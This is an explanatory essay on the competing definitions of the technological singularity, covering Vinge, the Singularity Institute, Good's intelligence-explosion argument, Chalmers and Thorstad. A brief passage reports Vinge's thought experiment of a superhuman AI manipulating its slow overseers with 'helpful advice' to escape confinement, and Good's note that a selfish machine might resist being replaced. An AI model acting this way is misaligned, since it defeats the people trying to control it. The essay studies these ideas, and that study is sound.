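# What "the technological singularity" means: its definitions and its loose use

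## Where the word came from and what a definition must specify

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in human history that new technology would cause. Most writers tie it to machines that match or exceed human intelligence, but some tie it to people with technologically enhanced brains, and a few don't tie it to any new kind of mind.

People who say "the singularity is near" therefore often mean different things. Some expect somebody to build a machine more intelligent than any human. Others have noticed that technology changes faster than it did in their grandparents' day and expect the pace to keep rising. Still others mean only that nobody can tell what the world will look like in thirty years. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted such claims into three schools, which he named Accelerating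 Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity* combines two meanings: the point at which innovation "radically transforms society", and especially the point at which artificial intelligence outpaces human intelligence.

Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) finds nine meanings in the literature, which he calls "an unfortunately large number", and notes that many writers combine several of them. Some of the nine conflict. In one, progress in some field becomes infinite by a fixed date, which Sandberg thinks few people, if any, find plausible. In another, the singularity is the moment when progress stops accelerating and begins to slow down.

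### Singularities in mathematics and physics

Mathematicians were the first to use the word "singularity", for a point where a function (a rule that turns one number into another) has no value or stops behaving smoothly. The usual example is 1/x. When x is 0.1, 1/x is 10, and when x is 0.001, it is 1,000. The result keeps growing without limit as x shrinks towards zero. The function has a value for every number except zero, where it has none because division by zero has no meaning.

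A singularity need not involve infinity. The absolute value of x, written |x|, is the number with any minus sign removed. Its values stay small near zero, but its graph is a V, which has no single slope at the corner. Mathematicians count that corner as a singularity too, because the graph is smooth everywhere except there.

A mathematical singularity can describe runaway growth when the horizontal axis is time. For example, 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is a fixed future date, grows without limit as t approaches T. This is a finite-time singularity. Exponential growth never produces one, because a quantity that doubles every year is still finite on any given date. Sandberg complains that critics who hear "singularity" assume that technologists must be predicting this kind of infinity, and so dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

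In physics, "singularity" is a term from general relativity, Einstein's theory of space, time and gravity. A typical black hole has a singularity at its centre, where the curvature of spacetime may increase without bound. Physicists most often define singularities by paths through spacetime that end abruptly, so that a traveller on one could go no further after a finite time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009, revised 2025), many physicists take this as a sign that the theory's description is breaking down, while others hope that it points to phenomena unlike any yet observed. Physicists also disagree widely about how to define a singularity precisely, so the technologists did not borrow a settled concept.

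A black hole also has an event horizon, the boundary from behind which nothing can escape, not even light. It is easy to confuse with the singularity, which lies inside it. General relativity still works at the horizon, but observers outside cannot see what happens within. Writers on technology have borrowed both ideas, often in the same paragraph. The difference matters because the usual rules may still hold in a future that people cannot foresee.

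### From von Neumann to Vinge

Writers usually trace the technological use of the word to the mathematician John von Neumann. The year after von Neumann died, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) published a memoir of him, "John von Neumann, 1903–1957", in the American Mathematical Society's *Bulletin*. Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Later authors tend to cite the memoir as "Tribute to John von Neumann".

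Later writers have relied heavily on that single sentence, but it establishes less than its reputation suggests. Ulam did not put it in quotation marks, although he used them for a remark of von Neumann's in the sentence just before. He gave no date for the conversation and did not say which speaker came up with the word. The essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012) nonetheless presents the words as von Neumann's own, and *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (Eden, 2016) also treats them as a forecast and as the "canonical definition".

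Ulam's sentence is about progress in general and mentions neither machines nor superhuman minds. Von Neumann did spend part of his last years on a theory of automata, but Ulam describes that work three pages later without linking it to the conversation. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the essay that did most to spread the term, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman intellect.

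The word "essential" is also ambiguous. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. For example, sin(1/x) swings between −1 and 1 ever faster as x approaches zero. We can't tell from Ulam's short sentence whether the two friends had this meaning in mind or just meant "fundamental".

Vinge first used the word in print in *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the *Omni* piece, he compared the arrival of intelligences greater than our own to the knotted spacetime at the centre of a black hole. He explained the name more bluntly in a 1995 *Wired* interview, kept in Elon University's records of predictions: "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

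Vinge gave his fullest explanation ten years later, in the slides for a talk at the Accelerating Change conference. Vinge (2005) wanted to name the development of creativity and intellect surpassing those of present-day humans, and he gave two analogies for calling this transition a singularity. In mathematics, he wrote, a singularity is a place "where some regularity property is lost", and not necessarily where anything becomes infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules profoundly change, and what lies beyond is less knowable than what came before. "Less knowable" is much milder than the "completely unknowable" of 1995, because it allows people to make some forecasts about what lies beyond, though worse ones.

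Eden and colleagues judged that the word owes more to black holes than to mathematics. That is right for the *Omni* piece. It is doubtful for the 2005 talk, where Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, put the mathematical analogy first, and for the conversation between two mathematicians that one of them later recalled. The distinction matters in practice because showing that no quantity can become infinite refutes some definitions of the singularity but does not refute Vinge's.

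### The basic terms

A few terms from artificial intelligence come up in nearly every definition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans in all intellectual work, though people disagree about which humans it should match (an average adult or the best expert in each field) and which work should count. Smarter-than-human intelligence is any mind that surpasses the most capable humans in general intellectual ability, which could include a person with a technologically improved brain. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

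Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI builds better AI, which then builds even better AI, with little human direction. The term refers to this process, not to a level of ability. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the name "intelligence explosion" to the rapid rise in machine intelligence that such a process might cause.

None of these things guarantees the others. Engineers could build AGI that stays at roughly the human level. AI could also take over much of the work of designing its successors while remaining worse than people at many other tasks.

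### Quantity, acceleration, discontinuity

The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea, divides singularity claims into three parts in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Anyone who makes such a claim has to name a quantity, assert that its growth will accelerate, and assert that this acceleration will bring a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad credits the scheme to Eden and colleagues, but they listed only two conditions, acceleration and discontinuity, and referred to "some quantity" within the first. Listing the quantity separately is an improvement, because it is the first thing writers disagree about.

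Eden and colleagues collected candidates for the quantity whose growth would define the singularity. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil tracks how many computations per second a fixed sum of money buys. The economist Robin Hanson looks at economic growth. The physicist Eric Chaisson prefers energy rate density, roughly the energy that flows each second through each gram of a star, an animal or a machine. Thorstad uses the general intelligence of artificial agents that improve themselves. He sets aside a family of weaker economic claims, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously. His case against the singularity therefore doesn't count against the forecast that AI will greatly speed up the economy, since claims about economic output rest on different evidence and face different objections.

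In 2016, Eden tried to close this gap by adding superintelligence to acceleration and discontinuity. He explained that the earlier definition had omitted it because he and his co-authors took it as implied. But it doesn't seem to be implied, since output could accelerate and daily life could change beyond recognition without any mind smarter than a human one. Ulam's sentence, which Eden calls canonical, describes acceleration and discontinuity but not superintelligence, so it does not describe a singularity under Eden's 2016 definition.

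The kind of growth a definition requires matters just as much. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) separates a "weak" singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a "strong" one, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. The paper favours the strong version because a quantity that goes to infinity passes every threshold anyone might choose, which removes disputes over where to set it. But machines a thousand times as capable as any person would not meet the strong definition if their capability stayed finite, even though most people would consider their arrival important.

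Whether a change counts as a discontinuity depends largely on the standard used to judge it. According to Eden, Chaisson accepts the acceleration and even the coming of superintelligence, but denies that superintelligence would matter more on a cosmic scale than the earlier emergence of other complex systems. Thorstad uses the scale of human history, and describes the discontinuity as a point beyond which humanity's fate depends largely on how people interact with artificial agents. Chaisson and Thorstad could therefore agree on everything that will happen and still disagree on whether it is a singularity.

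A usable definition should answer some questions that the scheme leaves open. One is whose minds become superintelligent. Eden thinks this ambiguity is the most damaging, because accounts of a machine singularity are usually about danger, while those of a singularity of enhanced humans are usually about escape from disease and old age. Another is how long the transition takes. In a soft takeoff it takes years, and people may argue about when it began. In a hard takeoff it takes days to months, or perhaps less than 100 hours in the version Vinge described in 2005. Sandberg adds the question of whether one system or small group pulls far ahead or the whole economy moves together.

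Thorstad's scheme also has a limit, since it requires acceleration. Eden and colleagues hold that all accounts of the technological singularity share this feature, but Sandberg describes a route without it. Suppose one scale measures both human and machine intelligence. Human intelligence stays at X, while machine intelligence grows in a straight line, Y(t) = a + bt, where a is the starting level and b the gain per year. The two are equal when t = (X − a)/b. Machines improve by the same amount in the year before that date and the year after, though onlookers may well perceive a sudden leap, because people notice differences near the human level far more readily than differences below it. If the singularity is the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, it happens as the lines cross, but under Thorstad's scheme it has not happened because nothing has accelerated.

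## The view that it is the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence

On the narrow definition, the singularity is the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. It happens when somebody builds or becomes such a mind, regardless of how fast technology was advancing beforehand or how fast change comes afterward.

Vernor Vinge did more than anyone to establish this view. In a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It had occurred to him there that things would change very soon after a human-equivalent intelligence appeared, because the creative impetus would no longer come from people. His January 1983 article in *Omni* moved the threshold from human-equivalent to greater-than-human intelligence. It predicted that "we will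 soon create intelligences greater than our own" and placed the singularity at that point. In the *Locus* interview, he still said the "fundamental reason" for the singularity was that technology creates something smarter than human.

### The argument of 1993

Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. The essay begins with the acceleration of technological progress, but only as background. Vinge wrote that the "precise cause" of the coming change is the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. He compared that change to the rise of human life on Earth.

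Vinge saw four ways smarter-than-human intelligence could be created. Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. The connection between people and computers might become so intimate that we could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. Vinge was more confident because there were several routes, and the failure of one would leave the others open.

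Vinge thought that "intelligence amplification", his name for extending human minds through networks and interfaces, was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because in humans the hardest development problems are already solved. He suggested projects such as chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and research on connecting nerves to silicon. The internet was advancing fastest of all, and he thought it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". He had hoped that amplification would also be safer than AI, but he ended up unsure, and he passed on a reviewer's warning that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

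The essay then argues that greater intelligence would lead to faster progress. Animals can invent things, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests a solution by letting creatures live or die. Humans can simulate "what if's" in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Minds that could run those simulations at much higher speeds would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals. They could also work on designing still better minds, which is the feedback argument I. J. Good made in 1965.

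This analogy is most convincing where thinking is the bottleneck, and less so where people must wait for experiments, clinical trials or construction. Robin Hanson objected in 1998 that progress had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become vastly faster over the twentieth century without much effect on the overall rate of progress. Hal Finney answered in the same discussion that computers might still do too small a share of the world's thinking to make a visible difference.

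Vinge based his dates mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He reported on a 1992 workshop where most participants thought hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. Vinge concluded, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He gave specific years because a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things within thirty years for thirty years. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) reprints the essay with notes from 2003, in which he still considered the range reasonable. If no smarter-than-human mind appears in the four years that remain, Vinge's forecast will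 have failed, but his definition will be unaffected.

### Technical riches without better minds

"For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," Vinge wrote. Without it, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

He took this contrast from the biologist Gunther Stent, whose book *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) predicted an end to progress. In Vinge's version, hardware stops improving in the early 2000s because nobody can automate the complicated work of designing it. People have very powerful machines, but no machine ever "wakes up". Many people living then would call it a golden age, but to Vinge it would be a world where the singularity had not happened. He noted that Stent himself had accepted that transhuman intelligence would be enough to overturn the prediction.

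The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 1998 that nanotechnology would not bring a singularity if engineers could build almost anything atom by atom but ordinary human minds still did all the designing, because the design problems would be huge. Vinge agreed, and expected tools and design problems to become so complex that progress as a whole would level off. A technology that could transform every industry would still not meet Vinge's definition, because the capacity of human minds would still limit progress, and better tools would not raise that capacity.

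In his 2003 notes, Vinge admitted that he had left out of the essay what he now thought was the strongest argument against a singularity, which is that people might build powerful enough hardware but never learn to organise it into a superhuman mind. His half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" holds that the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. Each doubling of hardware effectiveness would then raise that maximum by the same fixed amount, so exponential growth in hardware would allow at most linear improvement in software.

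Vinge never put the Counterpoint forward as a true principle, and it would not rule out a singularity on its own. Software improving in a straight line would eventually reach any fixed level, so superhuman software would still arrive, though later, unless hardware also stopped improving. Vinge would bet on the Counterpoint if the builders of very large systems kept to deterministic software engineering. If they turned to nondeterministic methods closer to biology, he would take it as a powerful clue that the singularity was on its way. Developers now train the leading AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, which is much closer to the second approach.

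### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished between a mind that exceeds ours by being faster and one that exceeds ours by being better, and he thought the difference was profound. He introduced the distinction while arguing that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine. In his example, you are locked in your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. One week for them would be about 19,000 years of thinking for you, and you would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that incidentally set you free. Vinge called a human-like mind run at high speed "weak superhumanity".

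"Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say what one would be like. To show why speed could not produce it, he imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Presumably it would not, because extra time doesn't supply what a dog's mind lacks. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence pictured the weak kind, and that the strong kind was the better guide to a world after the singularity.

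*What is the Singularity?* (2010), an explanatory text that circulated online, agrees with him. It calculates that thinking a million times faster than a human should be physically possible, which would fit a year of thought into 31 seconds, but it considers speed unimportant compared with better intelligence. As evidence, it compares humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet the two species' DNA is 98.4% similar. The remaining 1.6% of three billion base pairs, at two bits each, comes to about twelve million bytes, which is less than many computer programs. A fairly small change in the instructions therefore produced a very large change in ability. This is a fair argument that better minds need not be enormously bigger or faster. It doesn't show how hard the next such change would be to find, and by the text's figure the last one took five million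 years to evolve.

Whether weak superhumanity is enough for a singularity is less clear. In a 1998 mailing list post, Vinge discussed uploads, copies of human brains running on computers. He wrote that sped-up uploads would not become much greater within themselves, but that to the outside world a form of superhumanity would exist. The answer depends on how superhuman intelligence is tested. An ordinary mind running a million times faster than normal would do far more work per day than any human, but it might still fail a test that required ideas no human could reach in any amount of time.

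### From matching to exceeding

A machine that could do everything a competent adult can do would be an AGI on many definitions, but its creation would not be the singularity under this view, which requires intelligence that exceeds human intelligence rather than matches it.

Vinge expected machines smarter than humans to follow soon after machines as smart as humans. He observed that most of the controversy in AI was about whether a machine could equal a human at all. If it could, he saw "little doubt" that people could build more intelligent beings shortly afterwards. Two years later, in the *Wired* interview that Elon University preserves, he called his vision "very narrow" and described the step from human-level machines to smarter ones as "only a small leap".

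Vinge said little in either place about why the leap should be small, but his essay suggests a reason. He expected software to be the difficult part, full of false starts, so that human-level machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. The first program to equal a person would then have computing power to spare, and its makers could speed it up almost at once. *What is the Singularity?* adds that whoever built the first such program could buy, rent or take over more computers, perhaps hundreds or thousands of times as many as the project had used. Bostrom also thought the step from human-level machines to superintelligence would probably be much quicker than the step to human level, however long that took.

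The philosopher Max More took the opposite view in 1998. He found human-level AI relatively plausible and superintelligence much more remote. Vinge replied that most people he met had more trouble believing in the first step, but that doesn't answer More. The example of the dog supports More to some extent, because spare hardware makes a mind faster without making it better. But people, unlike dogs, can do research on how minds work, so fast human-level minds might discover in months what would take human researchers decades. The leap from a human-level machine to weak superhumanity does look small, but strong superhumanity depends on solving a research problem, and nobody in the 1990s knew how hard it was.

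### The Singularity Institute's formula

The most quotable form of the definition comes from the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Yudkowsky (1999) had proposed such an institute in *The Plan to Singularity*, where he defined the singularity as "the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence". The same document distinguishes "the old definition", which requires only the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, from the goal that he and his allies pursued. They wanted at least one such mind to have enough power to prevent catastrophe.

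The Institute's later wording drops the "a". The website Explaining the Future attributes "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence" to the Institute, and *What is the Singularity?* opens with the same words. A blog posted a copy of that text in November 2010 without crediting anyone, but the text refers to a book chapter by Yudkowsky as "our" work, so it is almost certainly the Institute's own.

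This definition does not mention machines. *What is the Singularity?* lists AI alongside brain-computer interfaces, biological augmentation, genetic engineering and the emulation of scanned brains. An earlier statement by the Institute, quoted by Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, also allows for enhanced brains and direct links between brains and computers. A person with a sufficiently improved brain would therefore count, if "human" in "smarter-than-human" means a human without such improvements. Under the same statement, such a mind would have to surpass the upper limit on intelligence that has held for as long as our species has existed, so being smarter than an average person would not be enough.

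*What is the Singularity?* states that "one mind significantly beyond the humanly possible level would represent a Singularity." It also predicts faster thinking and recursive self-improvement, but explicitly denies that the arrival of either is the key moment. It defines the singularity by smarter minds on the grounds that they would make the future genuinely unlike the past.

In practice, the Singularity Institute worked on machine intelligence. Its *Strategic Plan* (2011) gives its mission as ensuring that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", but proposes research on AI. Readers could easily have concluded that the singularity must, by definition, involve computers.

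### Two claims and an objection

In September 1998 Hanson gathered writers and researchers to discuss Vinge's idea, partly on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radically improving the human condition. The participants soon disagreed about what they were discussing. In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past.

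This left out much of the 1993 essay. Vinge now described near-vertical progress as "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. He called his singularity "a limited notion" and accepted that others could reasonably use the word for other things.

Hanson was disappointed, because he had hoped that a specific concept backed by a specific analysis would unify the discussion. He wrote to the list that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhumans would arrive and how fast things would then change, but Hanson complained that these were not part of the concept and that Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them.

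This criticism is largely right about the view as a theory. The two claims give no growth rate and no mechanism, so an economist has nothing to calculate with. The criticism is slightly unfair to the second claim, which concerns how well people could understand the changes as well as how big they would be. It is also weaker against the view as a definition, because a definition only has to identify the event. If the definition included the speed of the change, whether the singularity would be fast would no longer be an open question.

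Bostrom saw that the two-claim version doesn't settle whether a singularity has happened if superintelligence arrives and progress becomes extremely rapid, but people can predict what happens next. One could say that there has been a singularity and Vinge was wrong about its nature, or that there has been none. Bostrom called the question purely verbal, but wanted an answer so that people would stop talking past one another. Vinge's second claim makes the question hard to answer. Under the Institute's definition, the singularity has happened in this case because a smarter-than-human mind exists.

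Under this definition, cheaper computing, faster economic growth and atomically precise factories are not the singularity, however much they change daily life. A program that surpasses every human at chess but can do nothing else isn't either. Creating one surgically enhanced scientist who clearly outthinks every unenhanced person would be the singularity, even if the economy grew no faster the following year.

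Tools that people think with are much harder to classify. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. He did not conclude that the singularity had already happened, so he must have required more than a superhuman test score from a person using a computer. Yet two of his four routes to superhuman intelligence, networks and interfaces, also combine people with computers. He required the interface to be "intimate" without saying how intimate, and the Institute's formula has no rule for when a person and a computer become one mind.

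## The view that it is an intelligence explosion

Another group of writers defines the singularity as runaway self-improvement that leaves people far behind. In their view, a smarter-than-human mind only triggers it.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers separated three senses of the word. In a loose sense, it refers to ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, it refers to a point where speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers preferred a moderate sense, which he thought was perhaps the core one: an intelligence explosion through the process that I. J. Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Two years later, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, he remarked that most of the science fiction under discussion dealt simply with greater-than-human intelligence. That would have been enough for Vinge, but Chalmers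 wrote that it "falls short of a full singularity".

One reason to draw the line later is that a single brilliant mind might change very little if it only joins people in the work they already do. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) set out the argument that people have built on their gains from agriculture, science and computers, but have never been able to use those gains to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons. An AI could use such gains to improve its own mind, which would change how progress works.

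### Good's argument

Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he expected that once the first ultraintelligent machine existed, such machines would design all the later ones. Chalmers quotes Good's argument, which takes only a few lines, near the start of his own paper.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, he reasoned, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Chalmers and Yudkowsky both end the quotation there, but Good's sentence continued with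 the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. An online copy of Vinge's 1993 essay, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, includes this condition.

Good's definition makes the machine better than people at design, but an explosion requires a machine that can design something better than itself. Chalmers closes this gap for one generation. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so if it is a better designer than they are, it can design something better than the best machine they could produce, and therefore better than itself. For the next generation, the new machine must be better at design than its own designer by a useful margin, and Good's definition doesn't guarantee this.

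The argument also requires that the machine would build a better one, not only that it could. Good had noticed this problem in an earlier, more playful version of the argument, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one. His remedy was to let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

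The 1962 article is also more modest in other ways. Good thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would cost many times as much, but one with that of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. By "explosive" he meant only "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", not infinitely fast. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, although he thought it "odds on" that it did not.

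Chalmers later passed on a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. Suppose we teach somebody to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so this superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" must follow. This argument has the same form as Good's, yet it is hard to believe. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and that the limits of the brain may cause diminishing returns. Good's argument also needs a premise about how much of each gain carries over to the next generation.

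### Chalmers's version

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Unless something he called a defeater intervenes, he argued:

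1. People will create AI within centuries.
2. Once there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. Once there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

The arrival of AI+ would meet the narrow definition of the singularity. Chalmers's definition also requires progress from AI+ to AI++, and his reasons for expecting that progress are quite different from his reasons for expecting AI+.

To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relied on extendible methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible. Biological reproduction isn't, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Emulating a brain on a computer isn't either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without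 limit. Chalmers answered that a small finite extension is enough, because this step only has to reach a point somewhat above the most intelligent human.

Reaching AI++ depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence passes Chalmers's sample threshold for superintelligence, a hundredfold increase, after forty-nine generations. That takes about twelve years if each generation takes three months, and seven weeks if each takes a day. The thesis determines how many generations are needed but not how long they take, so Chalmers separately assumed that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than ours.

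Some critics deny that "intelligence" is a single, measurable thing. Chalmers replied that the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require it to be. The argument needs some capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming ability, and a link between that capacity and others people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If both conditions hold, he argued, the linked capacities will explode together. He admitted that whether the link exists is an open question in each case, and that it is more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

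Defeaters are whatever stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. They include disasters, shortages of resources, a lack of desire to build successors, and active prevention. Chalmers did not define a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity, because that would have made his conclusion nearly trivial. His argument could still be sound if a worldwide ban stopped all research on AI+, but not if researchers with ample resources tried hard for centuries and got nowhere. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely, although cadets and staff at the West Point military academy told him that the US government would not block AI+, for fear that a foreign power would build it first.

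### The growth equation

A simple equation shows how much depends on the returns to intelligence:

dI/dt = c·I^p

Here I is the level of intelligence, t is time in years, and dI/dt is the rate at which intelligence rises. The constant c sets the initial speed. The exponent p measures how strongly current intelligence speeds up further gains, after accounting for any change in how hard those gains are to find.

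As Thorstad explains it, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* derives p from the rate of improvement, which equals the design effort put into the system divided by the difficulty of improving it further. If a machine does the designing, effort may rise in proportion to I. In that case, p is 1 if difficulty is constant and 0.5 if difficulty rises with the square root of I. In Bostrom's explosive case, difficulty falls as 1/I, so improvement gets easier as the machine gets smarter, and p is 2.

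Let I be 1 at the start and c be 0.1 a year. The solutions are I = (1 + 0.05t)² for p = 0.5, I = e^(0.1t) for p = 1, and I = 1/(1 − 0.1t) for p = 2.

| p | I after nine years | Years for the first doubling | Years for the next | Years for the one after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 16.6 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

With p = 0.5, intelligence keeps rising but each doubling takes longer than the last. With p = 1, growth is exponential. With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. Intelligence reaches 100 after 9.9 years and 1,000 about a month later, and at ten years it becomes infinite in the equation, which is called a finite-time singularity. But the paths are hard to tell apart early on. After five years, I is about 1.56 with p = 0.5, 1.65 with p = 1 and 2 with p = 2.

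Yudkowsky got the same pattern in 1996 from speed alone. If computing speed doubles every two years of the researchers' own time, and the researchers are programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on. The whole series takes four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion. A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other.

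No physical quantity would follow the p = 2 curve to the end. The curve reaches infinity because c and p are held fixed, but a real machine has finite energy and matter, and its builders need some minimum time to make and test each successor. These limits must eventually slow growth. But Chalmers thought it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the limits of what physics allows. If he is right, intelligence could rise far beyond ours before levelling off. The limits therefore rule out a "singularity" in the very strict sense, but not in Chalmers's core sense.

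### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that an explosion requires. Its defenders must claim that machine intelligence will grow exponentially or even faster until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this so implausible at the outset that only very strong evidence could make it credible. Rapid growth often slows, as the growth of the world's population did.

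Thorstad's best-documented objection is that good ideas become harder to find. The US Food and Drug Administration approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling hardware capacity every two years from 1971 to 2014, in line with Moore's law, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so AI researchers would face it too.

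Research problems would get harder, but that doesn't rule out an explosion if research effort grows fast enough, and in an explosion the AI supplies the effort. Thorstad's own chip figures illustrate this. Research productivity fell eighteenfold while the rate of progress stayed constant, so effort must have risen eighteenfold, or about four doublings. Over the same forty-three years, capacity doubled more than twenty-one times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of capacity, even though ideas were getting harder to find.

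*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, gives the same figure of about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of input. The paper treats one as the threshold because, above it, each doubling comes sooner than the last if the output serves as the next round's input. For AI software, it cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of research input, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Another estimate, by the research group Epoch AI, runs from 0.8 to 3.5 across several areas of AI.

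These numbers can be converted into values of p in the growth equation. If r is the number of times output doubles for each doubling of input, input is all research done so far, and research effort grows in step with output, then p = 2 − 1/r. The central estimate of r, 1.2, gives a p of about 1.17, and the range for p runs from −0.5 to 1.7. With the same starting point and c as before, a p of 1.17 produces 2.7 after nine years, hardly more than exponential growth would, and reaches infinity only in year sixty. AI that did all the research might start with a much larger c, which would shorten all these times. Even so, growth is only just explosive at the central estimate and isn't explosive in the lower part of the range.

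Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

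How serious this is depends on the scale. Yudkowsky notes that a fixed gap in chess ratings means a fixed chance of winning, however good the two players are, so repeatedly multiplying the odds of winning produces a straight line on the rating scale. Chalmers had conceded that any argument like his will fail on some rescaled measure of intelligence, such as a logarithmic one. The relevant measure for an explosion is the ability to improve AI, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts track. But Thorstad is right that anyone who predicts an explosion needs to explain what will explode. Davidson and colleagues propose "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it, but its link to intelligence is based on past experience with language models.

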